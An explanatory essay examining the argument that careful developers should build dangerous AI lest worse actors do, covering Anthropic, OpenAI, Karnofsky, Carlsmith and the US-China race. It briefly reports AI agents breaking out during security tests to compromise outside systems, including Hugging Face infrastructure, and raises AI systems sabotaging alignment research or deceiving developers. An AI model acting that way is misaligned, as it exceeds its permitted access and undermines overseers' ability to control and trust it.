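# Should careful developers build dangerous AI, or refrain and risk leaving it to others?

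## What the argument says and where it arises

The worse-actor argument holds that careful people should build a dangerous technology because less careful people will build it otherwise. Physicists faced the choice of whether to help build the atomic bomb, and biologists have faced a similar choice over dangerous pathogens. Today the argument comes up most often over artificial intelligence, where some of the companies that warn most strongly about the technology also build it.

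A few terms recur in the AI dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Usage is loose, however. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI of any kind. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. AI is a clear case, since a model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who want to break in. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the most capable models of its time.

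The builders mainly fear misuse, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and losing control of the systems. Recent incidents have made loss of control less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had reached the internet during a security test and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, describes that incident and three cases in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests.

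### The five premises

The worse-actor argument rests on five premises and needs all of them.

1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. It matters who builds it.
3. A careful builder stays careful and influences others.
4. Joining adds less danger than it removes.
5. Taking part is morally permissible.

If nobody else would build dangerous AI, a careful developer who builds it creates the danger she feared, and she could have prevented it by refraining. In practice this is a matter of degree. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person, company or state did not. It depends partly on timing, so a rival who would finish two years later is only a partial replacement. Sharma reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could substantially reduce the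 risk if developers spent it on alignment. If he is right, a developer who brings the technology forward by a year does real harm even if someone else would have built it later.

If AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, a developer's care makes no difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers train and test a model and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more pessimistic. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a careful company working at racing speed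 may be much safer than a careless one with today's models but barely safer with superintelligence. That would remove the main reason for the careful company to build superintelligence, though it would not by itself prove that the company should refrain.

The premise about staying careful can fail in two ways. A builder may start cutting corners once money and competition arrive, and so become the worse actor she wanted to forestall. Or she may stay careful without anyone copying her, which makes her own models safer but leaves her rivals' models as dangerous as before. Amodei's answer to the second problem is the "race to the top", in which he hopes one company's safety practices will press its competitors to adopt similar ones. Some of Anthropic's own staff have doubts about whether the company will stay careful. Jacob Coxon, a scientist there, resigned in September 2026, warning that the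 company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the fourth premise is. Suppose a careless company's AI carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careful company's AI carries 10 per cent. If the careful company replaces the careless one, the risk halves. But a new company seldom replaces an old one. If both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the careful company had never existed. To get back to 20 per cent, the careful company would have to reduce its rival's risk to about 11 per cent, whether by setting an example, publishing its methods or persuading governments to regulate.

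That calculation also leaves out the speed of AI development. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set an example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety work. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that spreading them makes up for the faster race.

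Whether building dangerous AI is morally permissible is a separate question from whether it makes a good outcome more likely. A guard may refuse to beat a prisoner even if he accepts that a crueller guard will do it instead. If building a technology that might kill a great many people is wrong in the same way, better odds do not excuse it.

Few builders rely on the worse-actor argument alone. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Someone who relied only on the worse-actor argument could not make that promise, because the argument favours continuing even if AI is unsafe in careful hands, as long as it would be more unsafe in careless ones.

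### Researcher, company, state

The argument arises at three levels, and "bad actor" means something different at each.

For a researcher choosing a job, the worse actor is a less scrupulous candidate who would do the same work. Amodei says he faced the question of "whether to work in the field at all" as early as 2016. Researchers are usually easy to replace because a sought-after employer has other applicants, so the effect of one person's decision is only the difference between two employees. But a public resignation also serves as a warning, which hiring a replacement does not undo. Sharma describes Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as the latest trigger for calls to slow down from the heads of rival companies.

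A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model has in mind a careless competitor that tests less and releases sooner. Amodei says that he and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that its existence could lower the overall risk from AI. This is a claim about the whole industry, so good conduct within Anthropic is not enough to prove it.

For a state deciding whether to fund or protect a national programme, the worse actor is a hostile government. The Straits Times reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The larger fear is that a hostile government will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals.

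Careless competitors and hostile governments call for different remedies. A careless competitor endangers everybody, including itself, because its system may go wrong, so sharing alignment methods with it makes the world safer. A hostile government endangers its rivals most when its system works as intended. Sharing the methods with it might also make the world safer, but it might just give an adversary a more reliable weapon.

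People often move from one level of the argument to another without justifying the step. Even if China would build superintelligence whatever the United States did, it would not follow that any particular American company must build it. Amodei himself says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. So if Anthropic stopped tomorrow, its American rivals would probably still be ahead of China. The national argument therefore justifies Anthropic's own work only if those rivals are too careless to be trusted with the lead. That claim belongs to the company-level argument and needs its own evidence.

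### Kinds of restraint

Someone who rejects the worse-actor argument still has to decide on what terms to hold back. One option is unilateral restraint, which means refraining whatever others do. Anthropic did this on a small scale in late 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for a rival to agree. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei called the delay very substantial. Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

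Conditional restraint means refraining if and only if specified others refrain too. But if two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word and never stop. Lifland proposes to break this deadlock by going first. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, while negotiators seek an international deal. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

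Under coordinated restraint, several parties hold back together under a treaty, law or industry standard, with some way to check that each complies. These arrangements vary widely in how many parties they cover. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such a law would bind every company in the United States but would not directly restrict a laboratory in China.

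How much to hold back is a separate choice. A ban rules out a technology, while a pause halts work on it for a time. Pacing deliberately slows gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed pacing through unilateral, industry-wide and global steps.

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual explanation of why restraint is hard to sustain alone. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a medium sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Each suspect is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent. In the AI version, the suspects are two companies that can each race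 or slow down. Racing wins the market if the rival slows down and avoids defeat if the rival races, so both race and run a greater risk of catastrophe than if both had slowed down.

AI companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company races even when it knows that its rival has slowed down. Sharma describes a milder problem, in which a slowdown may look rational to a company if every major developer joins it, but becomes hard to sustain once the company believes that a rival is still accelerating. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game. It is easier to solve because companies need only proof that the others have slowed, which outside inspectors might supply. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, companies would cheat even with that proof, so an agreement also needs penalties. An executive who sincerely expects catastrophe from a race should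 be in the assurance game. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish that executive from one who talks the same way but would use a rival's pause to pull ahead, and who is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The dispute in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking for restraint while their companies went on competing. On 30 November Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt the development of dangerous models, and hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Two weeks earlier Anthropic had sold shares to the public in the largest such offering in history. The same month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before,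 according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He has since moved a little, saying on 20 November that he and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That same week his administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, a rule aimed at China that the L.A. Times described in *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Congress may go further than the president. The Business Times judged safety legislation more likely after sweeping Democratic victories in the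 midterm elections.

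## The case for careful companies at the frontier

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a version of the worse-actor argument. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made OpenAI's in a short email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, which he hoped would attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the staff would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked, and the project would actively support regulation. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*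 reprints it.

Altman did not explain why Google would be worse, but Musk's reason was that he feared a single ruler. In 2016 he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The founders also saw that they might go wrong themselves. In another 2015 email, Altman proposed a five-person leadership that included both men, and a pay scheme that separated income from the work to avoid conflicts of interest, as The Decoder reported in *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

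By September 2017 the founders were applying the worse-actor argument to each other. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and co-founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that the terms he wanted for a new company would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. The two shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one instead. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they thought their equity was good enough, and that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions.

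According to OpenAI, Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but in early 2017 the founders realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and therefore far more capital. A careful developer that wants to beat Google needs a budget close to Google's, and most people with that much money want a return on it.

### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work on frontier models because the most serious problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and correct its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow, because a technique that works on today's model may fail on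 the next. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence.

Anthropic conceded that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research meant to make AI safe could speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. But if the most cautious researchers only studied systems far behind the frontier, the work Anthropic considers vital would slow dramatically.

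How much this research is worth depends on how hard alignment is, and Anthropic declined to guess. If alignment is easy, the company's presence matters little. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic hopes to find safe training methods and spread them. If it is impossible, the company's job is to prove that and warn governments and others, so they can prevent the development of dangerous AI. But Anthropic also cautioned that, until very powerful systems exist, a world where alignment is impossible might look like one where it is easy. The company might therefore have to build something close to the dangerous system to show that such a system is too dangerous to build.

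This argument does not fully explain why a careful developer would stay careful or influence others. In his personal notes, *Anthropic*, Matuschak objects that the document does not discuss anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees will all face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also finds no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

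The worse-actor argument appears more plainly in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its AI model, Claude. Anthropic acknowledges there that it is developing a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The argument depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, which the company asserts here without arguing for it.

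Anthropic says commercial success is central to its mission because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. That explains why a safety-minded company would want to make money, but it doesn't show that the company would give money up when safety required it. If anything, the argument makes profit harder to give up, because an employee who accepts it can defend almost any profitable decision as a contribution to safety.

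### Three routes to influence

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest account of how a careful company might change what other companies do. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He made his case in July 2025 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, speaking for himself, not Anthropic.

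Karnofsky is far from neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president, who co-founded the company. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions, more than a year before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Karnofsky called the concern about his judgement legitimate. He said he had never cared about money but didn't expect people to believe him, and he asked them to judge his arguments on their merits.

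One way a careful company can help is to develop safety measures so cheap that rivals will copy them. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving help that it should refuse. He says that getting them to work took a good deal of effort, and making them cheap and practical enough for other companies took more. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its own merits. Doing this work inside a competitive company helps because most ideas fail when they are tried in a real product. Karnofsky says he can try out a half-formed idea at Anthropic, discover a hundred ways in which it breaks or costs more than expected, and fix them. A company that adopts a measure and still keeps up with its rivals also shows them that they can adopt it without falling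 behind.

Karnofsky had seen something similar work in farming. Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and he estimates that they have kept about half of the pledges, perhaps more. But this approach is limited. Cage-free eggs did not end factory farming, and companies that copy only cheap measures will leave out any expensive ones that turn out to be necessary. Karnofsky accepts this, and told 80,000 Hours that he sees no way to get the risk from AI down to a low level without government policy.

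The race to the top is a broader version of the same idea, and it works mainly through recruitment. If talented researchers prefer a company that takes safety seriously, its rivals have to become more responsible or lose people they want. The rivals may also come up with safety measures that the first company had not thought of. Karnofsky says that many of Anthropic's best people, for example, work there because they want to accept the "safety tax", the time and money that a company spends on safety instead of on competing. Attracting better staff partly makes up for that time and money. A company with weak models could hardly put this pressure on its rivals, because researchers would have to give up working at the frontier to join it.

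Competition for researchers can push a rival to be more careful even if it cares only about hiring. But researchers must be able to tell real caution from good publicity, and enough of them must be willing to change companies. Karnofsky worries that if more than half of the best safety-minded people joined the worst companies in the hope of reforming them, being responsible would become a disadvantage in recruiting. He suggests that eight or nine out of ten should join the most responsible company they can find, and the rest should try to improve a worse one.

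Wiblin's counterexample was xAI, Musk's AI company, which kept hiring after the press reported that its model Grok had started identifying as Hitler. Karnofsky replied that xAI does take some precautions and has a published safety policy, though it may care less about safety than its rivals do. The exchange suggests that the need to recruit can more easily push a reluctant company to adopt a safety policy than to adopt a good one. Determining whether competitors really followed Anthropic's example would require historical evidence.

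The remaining route is to inform the world, which does not depend on rivals changing their behaviour. A company with widely used models can see how people use them and what goes wrong, and a company with the most powerful models can find dangerous behaviour before it appears elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, built a system called Clio that tracks how people use its models while protecting their privacy, and its researchers have published cases of models behaving badly in fairly realistic tests. Karnofsky thinks that new evidence of this kind, or a visible accident, is most likely to cause a big shift in political will. But the company decides what evidence to publish, and may lose business by publishing it.

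All three routes require Anthropic to stay competitive without letting competition take over. Karnofsky once doubted that any company could do both. He says Anthropic has managed it so far, but that "this may not last". When Wiblin suggested that fiercer competition might soon absorb nearly all the company's resources, Karnofsky called that a very strong possibility.

### If one reckless company is enough

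Wiblin put it to Karnofsky that even if most companies became safer, the outcome might depend on the least careful one. A reckless company might build the most powerful model and lose control of it, or a terrorist might look for the model with the fewest safeguards.

Karnofsky thinks partial success is worth much more than this suggests. He imagines that the three leading companies take reasonable precautions, a weaker group behind them takes fewer, and a few irresponsible developers take none. Most AI systems, with most of the resources, would then be working to detect and stop the dangerous ones. He compares this to policing, where officers usually prevail despite many constraints that criminals don't face.

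In the invented example where a careful newcomer raised the total risk from 20 to 28 per cent, a failure at either company was enough to cause catastrophe. But if the careful company's AI can contain the careless company's, the newcomer may lower the total risk even though it brings some risk of its own.

Karnofsky grants some of the policing comparison's weak points. Biological weapons may be an exception, because a small group with an engineered disease might do more harm than a much larger group could prevent. His argument also requires the careless companies to be behind. If they are not, he says, "we do have a problem". The argument therefore gives a careful company a reason to stay ahead as well as to take part, and critics fear that trying to stay ahead will turn a safety strategy into racing.

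### Why Karnofsky thinks a deal would fail

Many critics of Anthropic see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which would make Anthropic part of the problem. Karnofsky agrees that their moral reasoning would be sound if the race were a prisoner's dilemma. People should not litter, for example, because everyone would be better off if people who think as they do refrained. But he thinks the prisoner's dilemma explains almost nothing about AI, because too many of the players do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and he suspects that others would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history.

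Game theorists use the term "deadlock" for a situation in which both sides would rather race together than slow down together. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game in how a company ranks the outcomes.

| Game | Best outcome | Second | Third | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only I race | Both slow down | Both race | Only I slow down |
| Assurance game | Both slow down | Only I race | Both race | Only I slow down |
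| Deadlock | Only I race | Both race | Both slow down | Only I slow down |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, both companies would be better off slowing down together than racing, so they could agree to slow down if they can trust or police each other. A company with deadlock preferences would be worse off slowing down together. Inspections would not persuade it to do so, because it isn't racing out of fear that the other company will cheat. Only something that changes its incentives, such as a law with penalties, will work. This fits Karnofsky's view that a low level of risk requires regulation.

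Karnofsky also addresses a subtler argument for holding back. Some decision theorists think a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If all the racing companies reasoned alike, Anthropic could treat its own restraint as a sign that the others would hold back too. Karnofsky sees little or no such connection. He told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic withdrew, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to be at the frontier.

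Karnofsky imagines that everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous stays away from AI companies and from any work that makes AI more capable. He expects this would slow progress only slightly, because investors would fund the remaining companies, which would hire much of the available talent. The slowdown would come mainly from losing the people who work on AI capabilities out of concern for safety. Karnofsky would like AI to slow down, other things being equal, but he thinks this withdrawal would be bad on balance because it would also end whatever influence those people have.

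He does not put a number on the slowdown or the lost influence, so his conclusion depends on his judgement of their relative size. History gives some reason to think he underrates the slowdown. According to Anthropic, several of its future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that AI improves predictably with more computing power and data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of today's models. People who worried about AI did some of the work that set off the present race.

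Wiblin suggested that a withdrawal might have mattered more around 2019, when there were few serious players and most of their leaders were worried. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thinks a withdrawal ten years earlier would have caused a larger delay, though still a moderate one, because others would soon have noticed what AI could do. He adds that the extra time would have been worth less, because hardly anyone knew how to use it. If that is right, a delay would be more valuable now, but worried developers have much less power to cause one.

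Karnofsky's view of his rivals is easier to test. When Wiblin suggested that some company leaders might secretly want a slowdown, Karnofsky said he would "have egg on my face" if most of them did, and that he would be astonished if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China did. The public calls for restraint from OpenAI's leaders in late 2026 are some evidence against his view. They show at least that one rival sees something to gain by asking for limits, which one would not expect in a pure deadlock. But OpenAI has kept competing, and a single determined company could be enough to keep the race going.

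### Joining a company one considers dangerous

Joe Carlsmith is more pessimistic than Karnofsky but also joined Anthropic. He is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of AI, before leaving in November 2025 to work on Claude's constitution. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), a lecture at Yale Law School, he introduces himself as one of the constitution's writers. Anthropic also credits Karnofsky as a contributor, so the company's "calculated bet" and the two men's arguments are not independent evidence.

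Carlsmith published an essay explaining his move to Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits, and thinks Anthropic could well play an important part in such a disaster. He argues that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not justify running that risk with current knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may build it otherwise. His case depends much more than Amodei's on the premise that someone will build it anyway, because Amodei also appeals to the benefits and to his belief that safe AI is possible.

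Carlsmith also doesn't think any company has an adequate plan. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or having AI solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean developers can control superintelligence without first making major scientific advances. Otherwise, they would have to ask less powerful AI systems to make those advances very quickly. Human researchers would find the work increasingly hard to check, the AI systems might be trying to sabotage it, and nobody could safely learn from the failures that matter most. Commercial and political pressure would make all of this harder. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year working out such a plan in detail, which left him more pessimistic.

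He concludes that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any company, Anthropic included, try to build superintelligence now. He wants a well-designed global prohibition until researchers know far more about how to build it safely. But he does not think it follows that Anthropic should shut down alone. His reason, which is close to Karnofsky's, is that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. He allows that Anthropic may at some point have reason enough to drop out by itself and work on advocacy and on alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it taking steps that would badly damage its business.

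### A good job at a bad company

Carlsmith leans towards thinking that Anthropic as a whole makes the world safer, though he is less sure than he would like to be. This is a separate question from whether he makes the world safer by working there. He thinks the good a frontier company can do, such as sharing evidence of danger or supporting sensible regulation, probably outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the race. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff might otherwise be doing valuable work elsewhere.

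Carlsmith does not think his decision to work at Anthropic depends on whether the company does more good than harm. As a rough rule, a new employee adds to whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm. But some jobs there can reduce harm. Suppose a company's existence adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and a safety researcher there finds a way to remove a tenth of a point. The researcher's work is good even though the company is harmful. Carlsmith says he knows safety researchers at organisations much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and believes they are right to be there.

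The same distinction can count against an employee who only speeds up the training of more powerful models, since that work may do harm even at a company that does good overall. It offers little help to founders, whose main contribution is that the company exists. It also leaves open whether a person may join a harmful enterprise for good ends. On that question, Carlsmith relies on his intuition that some of the people he knows are acting rightly, which will not persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

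Like Karnofsky, he has money at stake. He planned to accept Anthropic shares and already owned other AI investments. When a critic argued that people who judge the safety of AI should not profit from it, he agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that employees could lose a lot if the company dropped out of the race. He still decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly so he could give money away, but also for security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He said he would reconsider as his role changed.

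### Lending a good name

Safety researchers may also do harm simply by being on a company's staff. When a well-known critic of AI joins, outsiders may take it as evidence that the company is safe and press it less hard. This harm could outweigh the good the researcher does in the job. A researcher with a better reputation brings the company more unearned trust, so the harm would be greatest for someone like Carlsmith, who was known for writing about the dangers of AI.

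Carlsmith accepts that some of this may be unavoidable. He wrote his essay partly to limit it, by stating exactly how far his choice to work at Anthropic was an endorsement. He does endorse the company to some extent, because he trusts its attitude to safety more than that of some of its competitors. But he believes he worries more about misalignment than most people there do, and thinks he might have pushed harder for regulation. He does not feel obliged to defend what Anthropic does, or to speak out every time he disagrees with it. He arranged to publish freely about AI as long as he spoke for himself, needing the company's approval only for what he wrote about his own work there. Karnofsky is blunter, advising people who cannot judge an AI company by its whole record not to trust any of them.

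These replies work best for people who read them, and most of the public and most politicians will learn only that a prominent critic has gone to work for Anthropic. The company has reason to welcome that impression, since the race to the top depends on its reputation for responsibility. If researchers choose an employer by the safety experts it has hired, a company can attract them by hiring famous experts as well as by building safer models.

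## The case for a national lead over rival states

Americans who apply the worse-actor argument to states nearly always have China in mind, and say the United States must build the most powerful AI first. Unlike a company, a government can also try to slow its rival down, for example by blocking chip sales to it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view in *Against racing to AGI*. They define racing as a state making decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to hold back everyone else's. Before criticizing the case for racing, they identify four assumptions on which it typically rests.

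1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling AGI when rivals do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing to AGI or probably will.

A country has no need to race to build AGI if it is many decades away or if no rival is racing. Losing would also be much less frightening if AGI gave no decisive advantage, because the loser could catch up later.

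These assumptions concern national self-interest, so a Chinese official could use them as easily as an American one. The worse-actor argument must also show that the world as a whole would be much better off if the United States won than if China did.

### What American leaders want from a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the essay was influential in US policy circles. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory imperative for the United States and its allies.

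By September 2026 the administration was citing the race with China as a reason not to slow down. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* also quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." His September remarks seemed to be aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so they may be better evidence of domestic politics than of China's plans. In November he described a new dialogue with Beijing on testing models and reporting serious incidents, but it included no commitment to slow development, according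 to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Anthropic also wants an American lead. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they act now. The company is wary of the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. Amodei wants to combine pacing with limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers.

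Amodei and Trump therefore agree that the United States should stay ahead, but Trump thinks slowing down would give up that lead, while Amodei thinks a lead makes it possible to slow down.

### Spending a lead on safety

By Amodei's reasoning, a country well ahead of its rival can delay a model for more testing and stay ahead, but a country level with its rival would fall behind as soon as it delayed. Anthropic argues that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges the size of the US lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

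A national lead can give developers extra time for safety work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American models are nine months ahead of China's and both countries normally advance at the same speed. If the United States slows to half speed while China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China draws level after 18 months. In that time American developers make progress that would normally have taken nine months, which leaves them nine extra months for safety work.

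If chip controls also slow China to three-quarters of its normal speed, the United States' lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, and China needs 36 months to catch up. American developers gain 18 extra months instead of nine. This is why Amodei can ask for both a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible only if China slows more than the United States. In the example, the controls would have to cut China's speed by more than half.

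Amodei says the United States' lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is probably too short for the extra year or two he wants. The United States could not take two extra years by itself without falling behind, unless it also slowed China.

But it might not have to slow China deliberately if Chinese companies depend on copying. Anthropic says they have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. Soha's *Mỹ 'sẽ không còn tương lai' nếu thua Trung Quốc* reported that China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. If the accusation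 is right, an American slowdown would give Chinese companies less to copy, and the lead would last longer than in the example.

Theft could shrink a national lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a well-resourced state's most determined operations. They say AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. A rival that stole the leading model, and had the skill and chips to use it, could wipe out most of a nine-month lead at once.

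Someone also has to decide to slow down and let the lead shrink. A company that slows down alone will lose its place to another American company long before China catches up. The national lead becomes a buffer only if all the leading American companies slow down together. That probably requires a law or an agreement that the government permits, and a president who wants to keep the whole lead will not ask the companies to slow down.

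### What a lead would be worth

The case for racing is strongest if a small lead can turn into domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it can. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not necessarily one at level 29. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

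The usual argument for a national lead is that AI will speed up AI research. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, a lead of a few months could become very large. Anthropic expects something like this because a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find better methods, and increasingly capable models will do more of that research themselves. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such rapid progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI. In that case, no government would have the advantage.

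Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

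Anthropic's argument holds even if the winner would not gain total domination. The company says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like its own Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. That would be a serious danger even if the United States caught up six months later. But a six-month danger justifies much less risk than permanent subjugation does, and Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China won makes sense only if its victory would last.

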